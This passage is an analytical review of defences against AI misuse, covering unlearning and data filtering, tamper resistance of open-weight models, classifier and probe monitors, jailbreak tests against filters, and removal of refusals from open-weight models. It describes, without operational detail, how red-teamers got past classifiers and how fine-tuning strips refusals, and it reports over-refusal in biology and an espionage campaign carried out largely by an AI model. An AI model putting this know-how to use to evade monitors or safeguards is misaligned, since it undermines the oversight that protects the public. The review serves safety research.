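Filtering requires the developer to decide in advance what a model should never know. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called Selective Gradient Masking. The model learns from all the data, but what it learns from hazardous examples is directed into a designated set of weights that the developer later erases. Hazardous examples that the developer failed to label also tended to update those weights, so the method may handle documents that a classifier misses better than filtering does.

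*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the idea to millions of sources in one model. Its design, NULLs, divides each layer's neurons (units that each compute one number) into two groups. In the Wikipedia version, 500 neurons per layer are always active, and another 8,000, called sinks, are mostly switched off. Each article activates its own set of 100 sinks, which a random number generator picks using the article's title.

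Facts end up in the shared neurons or the sinks through training, without anyone assigning them. A fact that appears in only one article updates both the shared neurons and that article's sinks. Millions of other articles then overwrite the shared neurons, but few disturb the sinks, because two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, and once the model can predict it, there is little pressure to store it elsewhere. Facts that appear in many articles keep reinforcing the shared neurons and are stored there.

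Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on 6 million Wikipedia articles. When they replaced one article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most facts found only in the first article and kept those that other articles also contained. A model retrained without the first article behaved similarly. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to an ordinary model, damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

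They also trained a model on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as a single source. With that source switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them. Fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning within ten updates.

The design adds only one multiplication per neuron, and on four general benchmarks the model matched an ordinary one of the same size. In their tests, however, Ghosal and colleagues chose which source's sinks to activate for each query. A deployed system would have to make that choice itself, which may slightly increase the computation needed at inference.

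Switching a source off would not protect an open-weight model either, because anyone with the weights and the source's name could switch it back on. The developer would have to set the source's sinks to zero permanently. Every other article uses 100 sinks in each layer and would lose an average of 1.25 of them. The experiments tested switching, so they do not show how well permanent deletion works.

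Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove than knowledge of Harry Potter because it is scattered across many papers, and NULLs is designed to keep facts that several sources share. A developer would need to group all the relevant papers into one source before training, which requires much the same judgement as filtering. Ghosal and colleagues describe removal requests that do not match a predefined source as an open problem.

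### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that even if a model has no information about some harmful material, an attacker will not necessarily need a large number of updates to teach it that material. One of their measures of information is how much the weights reveal about the harmful data, and complete filtering brings this measure to zero.

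One of their examples is a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that receives a number *x*, either 1 or −1, and outputs *a* × *b* × *x*. The harmful task is to repeat *x*. If a developer releases the model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it always outputs 0, so its answers contain no information about the task. But a single update with a step size of 1 changes *a* to 1, and the model then repeats *x* correctly every time.

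Now suppose the developer releases it with both weights at zero. The output is again always zero, but the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither changes. The two releases contain the same information, yet one recovers in a single update and the other never recovers under this attack. A guaranteed minimum number of updates based only on information would have to hold for both releases, so it could not exceed one.

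The same thing can happen in large networks because many different sets of weights compute the same answers. For example, if a model uses only the product of two weights, the pairs (3, 4) and (1, 12) are equivalent. But adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the product by 0.4 for the first pair and by 1.2 for the second. Fine-tuning makes small changes to weights, so its speed depends on which equivalent form it starts from. A guarantee that doesn't take the form into account has to hold even for the one that fine-tunes fastest among those an attacker can reach.

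Rosati and colleagues also show that the order of training can change recovery time without changing the information. Their model has a single weight, *θ*, which is also its output. The loss is ½(*θ* − *y*)², where *y* is the correct label. Training starts at *θ* = 0 and makes *T* updates with step size *η*. One example is harmful, and its label *Y* is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The others are safe and have the label zero.

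The harmful example moves the weight from 0 to *ηY*. Each later safe example multiplies it by 1 − *η*. If *k* safe examples follow the harmful one, the final weight is:

*θ* = *η*(1 − *η*)^*k* × *Y*

An attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example with step size *γ*, which multiplies the loss by (1 − *γ*)² at each update. The table shows the case *Y* = 1 with four training updates and both step sizes set to 0.5, so each attack update cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value. The harmful example counts as recovered when its loss falls to 0.01 or less. An added row shows a model that saw four safe examples and no harmful one.

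| Harmful example | Final weight | Loss before attack | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen last | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 | – |
| Seen first | 0.0625 | 0.439 | 0.110 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| Never seen | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The attacker needs two updates if the model was trained on the harmful example last and three if it was trained on that example first. The weights hold the same information in both cases, since a positive weight means the label was 1 and a negative weight means it was −1. The model that was never trained on the example holds no information about it, but the attacker still needs three updates, so recovery time can't be used to tell this model from the one trained on the example first.

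The example is far simpler than a language model, but Rosati and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The model tended to recover a task faster when it had been trained on that task later.

### The filtered model in an equivalent form

Rosati and colleagues then returned to the *Deep Ignorance* models. They attacked the unfiltered model and the strictly filtered one by fine-tuning each on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, then tested them on another 100. They also attacked each model in an equivalent form, which takes almost no computation to produce and gave the same answers before the attack. The table shows average accuracy after the attack over three runs, which differed only in the order of the questions.

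| Model | Training questions | Unseen questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, equivalent form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In their original forms, the filtered model scored about 10 points lower than the unfiltered one on the training questions. Changing the filtered model's form removed that gap. Changing the unfiltered model's form instead made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous documents. A developer could therefore make a model look resistant to one attack without removing any hazardous knowledge, and an attacker could easily reverse the change.

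An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, also indicates that slow recovery does not prove that knowledge is absent. The unlearned model took an average of 252 updates to recover the task, while a version that had never been trained on it learned it in about 75. Rosati and colleagues also found that an equivalent form of the unlearned model cut recovery from 280 updates to 25, though they compared the two in only one run.

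The paper's introduction calls the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the form of the weights. The experiment does not support so strong a claim, because the two models drew level only on questions they had just trained on, where memorising the answers helps. On unseen questions the filtered model still trailed by 6 points, down from about 15. With only 100 test questions, that gap could be chance, so the result does not settle whether filtering retains an advantage.

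Rosati and colleagues used the full set of WMDP biology questions, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model in its original form scored 45.3% on the unseen questions. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions may have taught the models to exploit such patterns as well as, or instead of, any biology. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used exam questions rather than scientific papers. The exact argument about equivalent forms applies to plain gradient descent, so other training algorithms need their own analysis.

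Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues describe their result more narrowly, as a limit on what removing information can guarantee by itself. They don't claim that filtering is useless. This narrower claim is well supported. A developer can't infer from filtering alone that an attacker will need 10,000 updates, and a test that starts from the weights as released may overstate how many updates are needed.

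The result does not show that filtered models still contain the missing facts. Changing a model to an equivalent form can make it learn faster from an attacker's data, but the attacker still has to find data containing the facts they want. The result is also consistent with the finding that fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored none of the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

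## Evidence from deployed systems

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI train their models to refuse harmful requests, but also run external defences around them. Anthropic has measured and published how much protection its external defences add and how much computation they need.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system in which two classifiers guard a Claude model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other rates the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

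The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with buying restricted ones. A language model writes example conversations from the list. Anthropic translates and rewords these conversations, disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks, and then trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining the classifiers, without altering the main model.

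Sharma and colleagues tested the system on a set of jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the training data. It refused 14% of them when it relied on the model's own training alone, and more than 95% when the classifiers were added. These prompts were designed to get past refusals, so 14% is not the model's refusal rate for harmful requests in general. Some of the answers may also have been useless to an attacker.

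The classifiers added 23.7% inference overhead and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 queries. In the earlier 600-token example, that overhead would raise the computation from 9.6 to 11.9 TFLOPs.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack (red-team) an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did, so this result does not apply to the system whose costs appear above.

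Anthropic traced one participant's apparent success to a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Refusals trained into the weights cannot fail this way, because they don't need a separate program to cut off the answer.

### Later attacks and a cheaper design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the original design. Some scattered a request through harmless-looking text. Others had the model write answers that could be understood only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not see. Disguises like these can also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

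The researchers then tried three new designs:

- **Exchange classifier:** one classifier reads the answer together with the question.
- **Two-stage classifier:** a small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
- **Probe and classifier:** a probe on the main model's activations replaces the small classifier and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

In the table, a flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Computation is scaled so that the original design equals 100.

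| Design | Computation | Attempts | Flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe-based system refused one query in 2,000 (0.05%) during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. This is far below the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper, but slightly above the rate for the two earlier designs.

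Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system. One of them found a flaw after 30 hours, but nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Four of the 13 attacks on the original design worked on all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work, and so did one attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Paid volunteers' failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore does not rule one out. The five flaws in the table come only from the programme.

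One flaw is also too few to show that the last design is the most robust. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 flaws on average. If flaws turned up independently, testers would find one or none about half the time at that rate, and about 12% of the time at the original system's rate. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between rounds.

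### What 3.5% means for one query

The 3.5% is a share of the original classifiers' computation, not the main model's. If the original classifiers added about 23.7% to inference compute, the new system adds 3.5% of that, or roughly 0.8%. In the 600-token example, that is 0.08 TFLOPs on top of 9.6. These figures are approximate because the 23.7% comes from a different build of the classifiers.

Nearly all of this computation goes to the few queries that the probe sends to the larger classifier. In the two-stage system, that classifier checked 10% of traffic and used about 23% of the computation. If it checked 5.5% instead, its share of the original system's computation would be 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55, or 3.5, so the probe must use almost none. A query that reaches the classifier therefore needs about 15% more computation, while other queries need almost no extra computation.

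For a model with 8 billion weights, a linear probe like this one needs about half as much computation as the probe Zou and colleagues tested, because it only multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results.

Trained-in defences are therefore no longer the only ones that add almost no computation at inference. They can even add more than this system does if users have to ask again after a refusal. In the earlier example, the extra refusals from circuit breakers increased average computation by 2%, compared with 0.8% for this system.

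### Probes and self-assessment as monitors

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives three reasons to keep defences out of the main model's weights. Training robustness into the model risks side effects on its other abilities, makes the defence harder to patch, and complicates an already complex training process.

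The study compared several ways to reuse the model's activations to detect prompts about biological weapons. Averaging the probe's scores over a whole prompt worked badly for long prompts, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average. A running average worked better:

running score = 0.5 × current token's score + 0.5 × previous running score

The system evaluates the prompt by its highest running score. If five consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.054, but the running score peaks at about 0.87.

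This probe detected harmful prompts about as well as separate classifiers that used between 2% and 9% of the main model's computation. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier worked slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25%, and required only about 4% in an illustrative calculation. Some of the test prompts came from people who were attacking other Claude systems and did not know about these detectors.

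The later red-teaming partly fills that gap because people attacked a working system that included a probe, but it did not test the probe alone. If an attacker can keep the probe's score low, the exchange never reaches the larger classifier, and attackers have already broken other activation-based defences. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the best probe missed about 1.4% of harmful answers, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

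Anthropic has since added a monitor that uses the main model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes appending a short instruction to assess the conversation after each of Claude's responses. The system has already stored the intermediate results for the conversation, so it only needs to process the instruction and generate a brief reply. If these took 100 tokens together, they would add 17% to the computation for the 600-token example but only 1% for a 10,000-token task.

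On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates don't count any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Self-assessment also flagged 1% of harmless conversations, which may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to review but is 20 times the refusal rate of the probe-based system.

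### Jailbreaks against whole systems

Most published jailbreak tests target a model without the filters a provider would run around it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested existing attacks against seven models and six filters. An attack on a filtered model succeeds only if the prompt gets past the filter, the model gives a harmful answer, and that answer also gets past the filter.

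TAP is an attack in which a language model searches for a working prompt. It succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B without a filter. The table's TAP column gives the share of attempts that the filter missed at every stage it checks. The other columns come from a separate test on requests without jailbreaks.

| Filter | TAP attempts missed | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
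| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation service | 28% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 97% | 12% |
| o3 used as a filter | 1% | 99% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because a filter that flags everything will detect every attack, and PromptGuard flagged every harmless request. A provider also has to choose its filter before knowing which attack will come. When the target was Mistral-7B, Llama Guard missed none of the attempts from one attack but 26% of those from another.

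The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, are better evidence that filters help. It missed at most 5% of the attempts from any of the nine attacks on Mistral-7B. It also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, although these were meant to cover the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones and would be rare in ordinary traffic. Using o3 to check one conversation cost about a cent.

These attacks took no account of the filters. Xin and colleagues then had TAP keep searching until its result also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of search rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

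The researchers see this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but 1.7 times as many rounds is a small obstacle for an automated attack. The test covered only one, fairly weak filter, and a stronger one might have held up better. Tests of the model alone still overstate how often an unprepared attacker succeeds against a deployed system.

### What providers run now

Anthropic keeps some of its current products' defences separate from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has additional cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for version 5.1. Anthropic evidently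 does not think the defences the two products share are enough for general release.

External safeguards are also easier to change after release. In July 2026, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the jailbreak behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones.

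A month later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate in one field. If a system refuses 0.05% of all queries, and all of those refusals are in a field that accounts for 1% of queries, it refuses 5% of the queries in that field.

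OpenAI also uses several layers. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes models that withhold details a novice could misuse and monitors that block unsafe answers. A blocked answer triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. OpenAI can also suspend the user's account.

Defences trained into models are still improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. But Astra is also more capable, and OpenAI concluded that it meets the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards that robustly prevent malicious use.

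xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes refusal training, input filters and a fixed system prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a 2026 model card, mentions jailbreak resistance under known limitations and says that work to improve it continues.

These documents are better evidence of which defences providers use than of how well they work, because the providers choose the tests and decide what to publish. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, is a redacted version of an internal document. Some redactions protect information that attackers could use, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the argument. Outside groups, including the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, have red-teamed versions of Constitutional Classifiers, which partly addresses this problem.

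Comparing providers is also difficult. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. One company's "high-risk" flaw may therefore differ in severity from another's.

A lack of reported jailbreaks is weak evidence that none have worked, because successful attackers have little reason to report them. Researchers can claim a bounty, but someone who wants to misuse the model would rather keep the method secret so that it keeps working. Anthropic says that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June 2026 that its other methods had missed. Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The model carried out most of the operation.

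Even a complete record of attacks would be of little use for judging safety fine-tuning alone, because when a layered system stops an attack, the refusal training, the classifier or the account review may have stopped it. Few providers publish results with each layer switched off, as Sharma and colleagues did for their classifiers.

### Altered open-weight models in circulation

Users of open-weight models can make that comparison because they can run the models without any external defences. Many also remove the refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, a site where people share models, for models deliberately altered to remove safety behaviour. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people posted 3,471 such models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which were compressed to run on ordinary computers.

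Production rose from about 89 originals a month to 338 after an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025. Most earlier methods had required some knowledge of how the models work.

Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. The hosting site could remove these accounts, but this would only partly limit the supply, because deleting an original does not delete copies on other accounts and sites. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but the other two had posted about three and a half times as many copies.

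10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models. It used a language model to sort them, which classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the most common type, at 37%. The counts cover entries on the sites, not distinct sets of weights or people harmed.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reported an earlier search that found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The altered models had been downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, and the site had flagged only 16.5% of them as violating its content policy. The two searches found similar totals despite covering different periods, so the researchers probably defined "altered model" differently. Both searches show that removing refusals is common outside laboratories, but neither measures the resulting harm.

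### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had OpenAI's own training methods and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

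OpenAI first removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, using reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. This result agrees with the smaller tampering experiments described earlier, but here the developer defeated its own latest safety training.

The researchers then trained the model further in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity. The altered model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it performed about as well as o3. Taking a majority vote over many answers, which uses more computation, did not improve its biology scores.

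OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues also found that other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They had not fine-tuned those models, so they may have underestimated what attackers could already do.

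OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in pre-training, with little visible effect. The closed model o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction, performed about as well in biology as the model trained with it, once o4-mini's refusals were removed. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the more successful filtering by O'Brien and colleagues and suggest that the details of the filtering matter. Halving the data still leaves the model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it.

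The study is unusually demanding for a developer's test of its own model, because it gave the attacker methods that few outsiders have. Those methods removed the model's refusals, so the reassuring result came from the model's limited abilities. A more capable model with equally fragile refusals would not pass the same test.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that leading open-weight models were less than a year behind leading closed models. If that gap has not widened, some open-weight models would have reached a level comparable to ChatGPT Agent's by the second half of 2026, and their developers could no longer use the argument that supported releasing gpt-oss.
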